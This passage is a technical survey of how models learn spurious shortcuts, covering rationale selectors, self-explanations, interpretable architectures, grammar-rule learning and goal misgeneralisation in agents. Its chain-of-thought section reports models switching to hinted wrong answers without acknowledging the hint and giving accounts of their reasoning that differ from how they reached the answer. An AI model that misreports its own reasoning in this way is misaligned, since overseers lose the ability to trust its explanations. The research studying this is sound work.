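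In one example from *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) insert the sentence "The tea looks horrible" into a review that praises a beer's appearance. The review of the beer is still positive, but a classifier that reads the full text now labels it negative. Their rationalizer, which selects the words the predictor sees, leaves out "horrible", so the predictor still labels the review positive.

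### Inserted sentences

Chen and colleagues tested two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, against a full-text classifier. All three used BERT, a pretrained language network. VIB samples its masks at random during training, while SPECTRA calculates them by solving an optimisation problem. The five datasets involved checking claims against a passage (FEVER), answering questions about a passage (MultiRC and SQuAD), and judging reviews of a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness.

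At test time, the researchers inserted random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence written to resemble the question or review. For the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", they added "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." The first two kinds of insertion lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points. The table gives scores before and after the third kind, averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text. Scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

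| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues summarise the drops as under 10% in many cases for rationale models, compared with 11% to 27% for full-text models, though the full-text drops in the table range from 7.7 to 34.3 points. On SQuAD, both rationale models lost less than the full-text model but still scored lower after the insertion, because they had started lower. The mask brought a large gain in final accuracy only on the beer reviews.

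On the hotel reviews, the mask made things worse, apparently because of the wording of the inserted sentences. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the adjective was "old" or "new". On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel model had evidently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. Once it had selected "dirty", the predictor had little other text to outweigh it.

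The sentence's position also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

#### Human rationales and extra training sentences

Chen and colleagues also trained VIB to select the sentences that people had marked as evidence. By their summary, inserting a sentence into the text then lowered its scores by 4 to 10 points more than without this supervision. On MultiRC, the supervised model selected the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the unsupervised one. However, supervision had also raised the scores on unaltered text. The insertion removed this advantage and left the two versions with almost the same scores: 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 for both on SQuAD.

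Accuracy depended most on whether the mask hid the inserted sentence. With the sentence at the start of a FEVER passage, VIB was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the real evidence and left out the insertion, but 73.6% of the time when it selected the insertion and left out the evidence. It made the ideal selection in just 32% of cases.

Augmented rationale training inserts two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalises the rationalizer for selecting them. On FEVER, the share of ideal selections rose to 65%, and accuracy on passages with inserted text rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. Across models, the training reduced the accuracy drop caused by inserted text by at most 4.9 points. It raised a full-text model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, even though that model also learned to identify the evidence. The extra data seem to help more when the model can mask the sentences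 it learns to reject.

These experiments test whether a model ignores irrelevant text that first appears at test time. Shortcuts are harder to avoid because the irrelevant text has predicted the label throughout training.

### Why a selector can choose spurious words

Most rationalizers learn to select the text *Z* that gives the most information about the label *Y*:

$$\max_Z\ I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

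*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once the selection *Z* is known. This objective rewards any text that predicts the label, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of predicting the smell score from a beer review. One sentence of the review describes the smell, another gives an overall verdict, and a third describes the palate, meaning the taste and feel of the beer. The overall verdict depends partly on the smell, and beers that smell good often taste good. In this example, each sentence alone predicts the score correctly 90% of the time and so provides 0.53 bits of information. The objective therefore does not favor the sentence about smell.

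One remedy is to divide the training data into groups, such as reviews of different brands, and look for text that predicts the label equally well in every group. For example, half the reviews in one group might praise the smell, compared with 60% in another. The table shows how often the score is positive when a sentence is positive, and how often it is negative when the sentence is negative.

| Sentence | First group | Second group |
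|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90% and 90% | 90% and 90% |
| Overall verdict | 90% and 90% | 92.6% and 86.7% |
| Palate | 90% and 90% | 91.2% and 88.3% |

Only the sentence about smell has the same relationship with the label in both groups. To find such text, Chang and colleagues added a second predictor that also receives each review's group as input. If this information improves its predictions, the selected text's relationship with the label differs between groups, and training penalizes the rationalizer.

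One test of the method used film reviews with added commas and full stops. The punctuation matched the label in 90% of reviews in one training group and 70% in the other, but in only 10% and 30% of reviews in the two test groups. An ordinary rationale model selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.3%. The new model never selected it and had an accuracy of 87.1%. As with group DRO, part of the gain comes from extra information, because someone has to divide the data into groups in which the shortcut's reliability differs.

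Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, avoid the need for groups by scoring the text that remains after the selection has been removed. The rationalizer looks for the selection whose removal changes the prediction most:

$$\max_Z\ \text{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\ \|\ P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big)$$

Here *X* is the full text and $X_{-Z}$ is the text without the selection. If a spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, removing the spurious feature changes nothing, so training does not push the rationalizer to select it. The method improved the overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4%.

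The condition doesn't always hold. In Chang and colleagues' example, removing the sentence about the palate doesn't change the prediction if the other two sentences remain, so the method would correctly ignore it. But removing the overall verdict changes the prediction exactly as much as removing the sentence about smell, so the method can't identify which is core. And if a spurious feature always accompanies the core feature in training, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction.

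#### Shortcuts that the selector creates

Like a selector for images, a rationalizer can encode the label in which words or punctuation it selects. It could select a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, and the predictor could learn this code even if punctuation didn't predict the label in the original data.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, whereas a predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments. They take this as evidence that the selection created shortcuts. But the accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so the predictor may have memorised the fragments.

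A second experiment tested for such codes more directly. The researchers trained an attacker to select text from a negative review that would make the predictor answer "positive", and vice versa. It succeeded very often against an ordinary rationale model. They then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability on those selections, and the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. The F1 score for overlap with human rationales rose by up to 9 points. This suggests the models selected more relevant words, but the researchers didn't test them on reviews where a known shortcut had stopped working.

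A model's rationale can change even when its answer doesn't. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) inserted words into the input that greatly changed which text the models selected as the rationale but left their predictions mostly the same. Training on human rationales did not prevent this.

### Models that write an explanation

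A model can also write a rationale in its own words, which researchers call self-rationalisation. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) compared models trained to give only an answer with models trained to give an answer followed by an explanation. The models were two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

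Some words in the inference data can be used as shortcuts to the label. "Sleeping", for example, often appears in pairs labelled as contradictions. The researchers made a "hard" test set in which such words pointed to the wrong label. They also used CAD, in which people had edited sentences to change the right answer, and HANS, which tests for reliance on superficial sentence structure. The table shows BART-large's accuracy after training on 1,000 examples, and how it changed when the training data included explanations. In the last column, the explanations came from other examples.

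| Test | No explanations | Matching explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| CAD | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hard test set | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The gains were small but depended on the explanations' content, so regularisation alone doesn't account for them. On the commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7.

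With more training data, the benefit often disappeared or reversed. On the inference task, explanations helped the BART and GPT-2 models when there was little data, but made the smaller BART model and both GPT-2 models rely more on shortcuts when there was a lot. Results for T5 and for the commonsense questions were mixed. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

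These models wrote the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect that label. Explanations could help only by changing what the model learned in training. They were also extra human annotations that the comparison models did not receive.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but it does not restrict what the model can use, because the model still has access to the whole prompt, including any misleading hint, while it writes the answer. The predictor in an extractive model, by contrast, never receives the words that the mask hides.

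#### Whether the reasoning mentions the shortcut

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it before, and that it appeared in the answer key. Depending on the model, 20% to 45% of answers switched to the hinted option. Some may have switched by chance, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer.

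A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the cases where the answer had switched. It did in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier choice only 35.5% of the time, but acknowledged one about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time. The acknowledgement rate was only weakly related to model size.

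These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time here but 39% of the time in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. That study found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates also depend on which text a person reads. By a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6%.

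In most cases where a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint. These acknowledgements could help someone find and remove a shortcut, but they didn't stop the models from using it.

Models can also leave shortcuts that researchers didn't plant out of their stated reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly from memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer without valid reasoning at average rates of 12% and 14%, and some mid-sized models did so at rates of up to 28%. Faulty written reasoning doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, since the model may have reasoned correctly without writing down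 every step.

Removing the shortcut is a more reliable test. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the model answers correctly with a hint in the prompt but incorrectly without it, regardless of the reasoning's content.

#### Whether reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long models reasoned. In one task, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor (its correlation with the real grades was 0.73). Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied on study time fairly well, but as its reasoning grew longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend. Adding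 a few students with their real grades to the prompt largely corrected the problem.

In another task, models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple, an orange and some irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% with long reasoning. When the researchers didn't set DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length, its accuracy with five distractions was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. The drop didn't appear when they set the length, so long reasoning may have been a sign of confusion rather than its cause.

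Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where reasoning hurts. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information in the questions, models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. Reasoning therefore doesn't generally make models more vulnerable to distractions, but it doesn't reliably protect them either. Newer models may behave differently.

Training can teach a model to skip steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models learned to solve small arithmetic problems step by step. Problems containing certain numbers were likely to have an answer of zero regardless of the intermediate result, and the models relied less on that result in those problems.

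Some methods try to make the answer depend more on the reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models often worked backwards from the answer options in questions about what other people believe. Making them reason first and only then match their conclusion to an option reduced this. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, compares the probability of each next word with and without the reasoning, and favours words that the reasoning makes more likely. This raised accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks without further training. Tests that replaced the reasoning with correct or random text showed that the answers also depended on it more. But this dependence helps only if the reasoning is sound, which it is not when it cites a misleading hint as evidence.

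## Language models built to be readable or to follow grammar

Besides single words such as "sleeping", a language model can use word overlap between two sentences as a shortcut. In many training sets for natural language inference, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can learn to answer "follows" whenever the words match. This rule fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, a test from 2019, contains only pairs with high overlap, and in half of them the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, BART-large scored 50.2% on HANS, which is no better than guessing.

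### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that newer models can tie sentence patterns to subject domains. A pattern is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. A model that correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense.

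To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each domain had its own pattern, with wording too neutral to reveal the domain. They then changed the prompts. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy. In the last column, the facts appear in a pattern used for another domain in training, for example a fact about a country in the pattern for genres.

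| Model size | Training wording | Antonyms, same pattern | Random words, same pattern | Paraphrase, new pattern | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 90% | 22% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 40% |

Replacing words with their antonyms barely affected accuracy, although it changed or destroyed the meaning. Using another domain's pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points. If the models had only memorised which country goes with which city, the pattern would not have mattered. A paraphrase hurt the smallest model's accuracy almost as much, so any unfamiliar wording was a problem for it. The largest model remained accurate on paraphrases, so its drop to 40% with another domain's pattern is better evidence of a link between pattern and domain. The low scores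 with random words suggest that the Paris example is unusual and that nonsense normally prevents a correct answer.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this fine-tuning. On prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% with familiar patterns to 48% with unfamiliar ones, and its accuracy on an inference task fell from 61% to 46%. Llama-4-Maverick lost only 3 points on the inference task. However, the researchers didn't know exactly which patterns each model had seen with which task, so they used each model's accuracy on the original wording to decide which patterns were familiar, and this choice may explain part of the gap.

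### Steerling-8B

If a model's internal workings were readable, someone might notice it responding to a sentence's pattern instead of its meaning. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways to build in readability: using functions simple enough to plot, tying internal units to named concepts, keeping different kinds of information apart, dividing the work among modules, and leaving most connections or units inactive.

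*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs built around named concepts. It produces text by filling in masked tokens (words or parts of words) in blocks of 64. Before training, an automatic pipeline labelled passages of text using a set of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects to tone.

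Just before the output, the model has a hidden state *h* at each position, a list of numbers that summarises the context. An additive concept layer divides it into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{leftover}}$$

Each named concept has a learned direction $K_i$, and $k_i$ is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the concept is present. The unnamed concepts work the same way but have no labels, and there are about three times as many of them. They are meant to represent information the named concepts miss. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from all the concepts and the leftover.

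Unlike a strict concept bottleneck, this layer lets all information through when the model is in use. ε is what remains after subtracting the concepts, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. To discourage reliance on ε, training randomly switches it off, at first 10% of the time and later 30%. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε completely, but kept it because performance dropped too much.

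#### How much of the output the names explain

Concept contribution, one of the readability measures used for Steerling-8B, is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the leftover part, using absolute values. Steerling-8B reached 87.6% before instruction tuning and 89.3% after it. But this measure also counts unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a score, unnamed concepts 8 and the leftover part 1, concept contribution would be 90%, even though named concepts supplied only a tenth of the score. A shortcut could therefore pass through the unnamed concepts without appearing under any label.

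The named concepts can also leak other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit this, the model often receives the true concept labels early in training instead of its own predictions. A further loss penalizes overlap between the unnamed and named concepts, but it detects only linear relationships. This loss rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction tuning, which means the overlap increased.

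A user can also add or subtract a concept's direction to steer the text, which might be a way to suppress a shortcut. In tests with 72 concepts, text generated with the direction added averaged 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 out of 2 for quality. The concepts therefore affect the output, but suppressing a shortcut without losing useful information is harder.

#### Cost and scaling

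The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With a fixed list of concepts, this share shrinks as the model grows, from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to an expected 1% or less in the largest models.

Madsen and colleagues measured the layer's effect on performance by training smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They tested both diffusion models, which fill in masked words, and ordinary models that write from left to right. They found no sign that the layer hurt performance more as scale increased. Loss fell slightly faster with computing power in the models with the layer, probably because the layer took up too much of the smallest ones. The four readability measures also improved with scale, including how accurately the model detected concepts and how well the words each concept promoted most matched its name.

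A curve fitted to the small models' losses predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six other models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. The models also differ in their data and training, so the concept layer can't account for the whole gap.

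These experiments measured capability, readability and steering. They don't show whether the concept layer makes a model less likely to learn a spurious correlation, or more accurate under a distribution shift. The pairs of small models with and without the layer would be well suited to testing this, since both models in each pair were trained on the same data.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling-8B's named concepts appear only at the end of a network that is otherwise hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections throughout the network sparse enough to trace. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a full network and gradually kept fewer weights, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Zeroed weights still received updates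 and could return if they became large enough.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of units and connections, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss on Python code. Disabling only the units in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task, which confirms that the model needed them.

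One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

#### A shortcut that the circuit revealed

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. To do this correctly, a model has to track how many brackets are still open. The circuit instead detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This works for short lists, but more tokens dilute the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

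| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket, correct |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets, correct |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on longer lists, and it did. This test under distribution shift shows how readability can expose a shortcut that nobody planted. But the sparse model had still learned the shortcut, and dense models of similar ability failed on the same lists, so sparsity brought no apparent direct gain here. Developers could use the discovery to repair the model, for instance by adding longer lists to the training data, which might help the dense models too.

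#### The price of sparsity

For a given total size, making the weights sparser made models easier to read but less capable. Larger models offered a better tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' internal activity, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one, but these results are preliminary.

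Most individual weights are hard to describe, even in a sparse model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, such as text near "called" or "shouted". A description passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

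By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable short description, compared with 9.6% for another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense ones. The sparse models were clearly more readable, but most of their sampled weights still had no reliable description. A weight with a clear description can still be part of a shortcut, as a bracket detector is in the list circuit.

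### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models already use a kind of sparsity called a mixture of experts, in which a small network, the router, sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the experts. An ordinary mixture adds the experts' outputs together in the same units, which can mix unrelated information. The model may therefore be no easier to read, even if different experts handle different subjects.

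*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert in a layer its own output unit. A router picks 38 of 768 experts for each token, and each chosen expert reads the whole input but writes only one number. Two other designs in this family, Monet and MoE-X, instead encourage sparse features within the experts.

A language model measured readability by describing each unit from passages that strongly activated it, then testing the description on new passages. The score is higher when a description fits its own unit better than it fits other units. The table also gives each model's loss on new text, where lower is better.

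| Model | Readability score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| Mixture of wide experts | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The ordinary mixture predicted text best but was the hardest to read, so sending tokens to different experts is not enough to make a model readable. Applying a sparse autoencoder to the trained dense model gave a score of 0.489, almost as high as the wide experts' score. The models used similar amounts of computation per token, but the dense model had far fewer total parameters.

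There is also good evidence that the readable units influence the output. After "A rectangle has four", the model normally predicted "sides". When the researchers added the values of seven units that had been active for a prompt about right angles, it predicted "degrees" instead. But neither this experiment nor the readability score tests whether the model relies on spurious features.

#### Filtering random noise

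There is better evidence that mixtures of experts resist noise. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) analysed linear models in which each input belongs to one of several tasks and each task depends on its own block of features. Random noise affects all the features. A mixture uses only the block for the current task, while a dense model always uses every block and so picks up noise from the irrelevant ones.

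In the simplest case, each task has one feature with signal variance *s* and true weight β. If a share *p* of the inputs belongs to the task and the noise has variance σ², the best weights are

$$w_{\text{dense}} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s+\sigma^2}\,\beta, \qquad w_{\text{mixture}} = \frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}\,\beta$$

With four equally common tasks, *s* = 1, β = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the dense model's best weight is 0.5 and the mixture's is 0.8. The dense model needs smaller weights because each feature contains only noise three-quarters of the time. Its average squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the mixture.

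The analysis compares models with the same total number of parameters, so the advantage doesn't come from size. However, it assumes that the router almost always picks the right expert. Sun and colleagues also found that mixtures of simple classifiers trained on a frozen language model's internal activity resisted noise better than a single classifier.

Resisting random noise, like resisting random label errors, is a different problem from ignoring a shortcut. A mixture would block a spurious feature only if the feature was in the block of an expert that the router didn't choose. A router could also learn to choose experts by sentence pattern, and then the routing itself would depend on the shortcut.

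### Grammar and word order

The designs above make a model easier to read without specifying which rules it should learn. Other researchers have tried to favour one kind of rule, based on the grammatical structure of a sentence instead of the order of its words. The standard test is to turn statements into questions. Two rules seem possible:

- The **linear rule** moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front.
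- The **hierarchical rule** moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which is correct in English.

The hierarchical and linear rules both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" This is another case of the selection problem, because the training questions include only sentences for which both rules give the same question. The final test includes only sentences for which they give different questions, so a model that consistently follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

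#### Models with tree structure

One way to favour the hierarchical rule is to give the model a tree, a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Ginn (2024) describes, in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues in which standard recurrent networks didn't learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples, but networks given the correct trees did. Later studies found that transformers trained from scratch also tended to use linear or counting-based rules. But a correct tree is extra information that the model has to be given, like an outline of the bird in a photograph.

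Ginn therefore tested the Tree Transformer, an existing design that has to find the phrases by itself. For each pair of neighbouring words, it estimates the probability $a_k$ that they belong to the same phrase. It multiplies these probabilities to get a value for words *i* and *j* that are farther apart, and scales the ordinary attention between them by the result:

$$C_{ij} = \prod_{k=i}^{j-1} a_k, \qquad \text{attention} = C \odot \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{d}\right)$$

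In "the dogs run", suppose the probability that neighboring words belong to the same phrase is 0.9 for "the dogs" and 0.2 for "dogs run". Attention between "the" and "run" then falls to 18% (0.9 × 0.2) of its usual value. The probabilities rise from layer to layer, so small phrases merge into larger ones.

After Ginn trained a version with 124 million parameters on 51 million tokens, nearly all the probabilities were close to 50% in the first layer, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. The formulas give exactly these values when a word's left and right neighbours get equal weight, so the model had learned very little about phrases. From the fourth layer on, it was practically an ordinary transformer.

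Ginn could still extract trees from small differences between the probabilities. In 93% of 5,550 simple sentences, the model joined "the" to the noun before joining the noun to the verb, as most linguists would. But in 82% of 12,000 sentences with an adjective, it joined "the" to the adjective first, as if "the big" were a phrase in "the big dog". On a test of detecting errors such as "the dogs that chase the cat runs", the pretrained Tree Transformers did only slightly better than comparable transformers. More training data might have produced clearer phrases, but Ginn suspects that the larger dataset made the probabilities more uniform than in the original, smaller experiment.

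#### The training data can choose the rule

Ordinary transformers can learn the hierarchical rule without trees. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that this depends on sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". The clause separates "keys" from "are", so a model that looks only at nearby words will have trouble predicting the verb.

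They trained transformers to form questions and, in some cases, also to copy statements. Every training set had the same ambiguous question examples and differed only in the statements to be copied. For each training set, they trained 50 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. None of the models learned the hierarchical rule when there were no statements to copy, or when the extra clauses came only at the end of the statements. When all the statements had a clause in the middle, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions, whether or not it had learned that rule.

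The statements that models learned to copy determined which rule most of them used to form questions, even though copying a statement doesn't show how to turn it into a question. Qin and colleagues explain that when clauses interrupt a sentence, tracking its structure is more efficient than tracking word order. Once a model has learned that structure for copying, the hierarchical rule for questions presumably requires little additional learning.

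They found a similar effect in a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. The linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun, which gives "The keys to the cabinet is here". When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, most models did worse than chance on new sentences without such a clause, like the one about the cabinet. They did about as well as chance on new sentences with one. As the share rose to 50%, most models learned the correct rule for both kinds of sentence.

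#### Unstable choices

The choice of rule could also change during training. Qin and colleagues tested the question models every 2,000 steps on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. In some runs, accuracy stabilized, always at either 100% or 0%. In others, it swung up and down, even though accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable. When 10% of the copied statements had no clause in the middle, some of the stable runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, even though they differed only in random seed.

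The variety of sentence structures mattered too. The models memorised particular sequences when there was very little variety, and usually settled on a general rule when there was a lot. Runs were least stable at intermediate levels of variety. Comparing two architectures using only a few runs of each can therefore be misleading, because one may have followed the right rule by luck.

### Biases suited to one kind of text

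If no single bias suits every task, a language model might benefit from different biases for prose, code and mathematics. Earlier experiments with learned activation functions found only small gains on English text. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, improved the method and trained more than 6,000 models on seven datasets. They learned one activation function for the attention layers and one for the other layers, then transferred only the 128 numbers describing the two functions to new models.

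Curves designed for a particular dataset improved results on that dataset in all seven cases. Curves designed for ordinary prose usually worked well on other prose and on code, but most curves designed for mathematics did worse than standard functions on prose and code. Within mathematics, most curves designed for one type of question did not work well on other types. Learned curves raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points in a model trained on many types of question, but by 3.5 to 7.5 points in models trained on a single type.

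The curves evidently captured something about the text's structure, because curves learned from shuffled text worked very poorly. But the models had only 40 to 120 million parameters, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones. The main measures were how well a model predicted new text from the same source and how accurately it answered new mathematics questions. A model can improve on both by using spurious features more effectively, if those features are as common in the new examples as they were in training.

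## Agents that learn the wrong goal

Like classifiers and language models, agents can rely on spurious features, though they choose a series of actions instead of a single answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. When the game changes, the agent may become incompetent and run into walls, or it may stay competent but pursue an unintended goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent can bring about much worse outcomes.

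To separate the two failures, they ask what best explains the agent's path τ. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward *R*. The other is that it was following a fixed rule *d* that links what it observes to an action, without any goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the probability of each reward or rule before anyone has seen the path. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and the first quantity is larger than the second. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on four kinds of path they constructed in a 20 × 20 grid.

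| Path | Reaches the intended goal | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | yes | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | yes | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the place where the goal used to be | no | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route | only by chance | 0.0674 |

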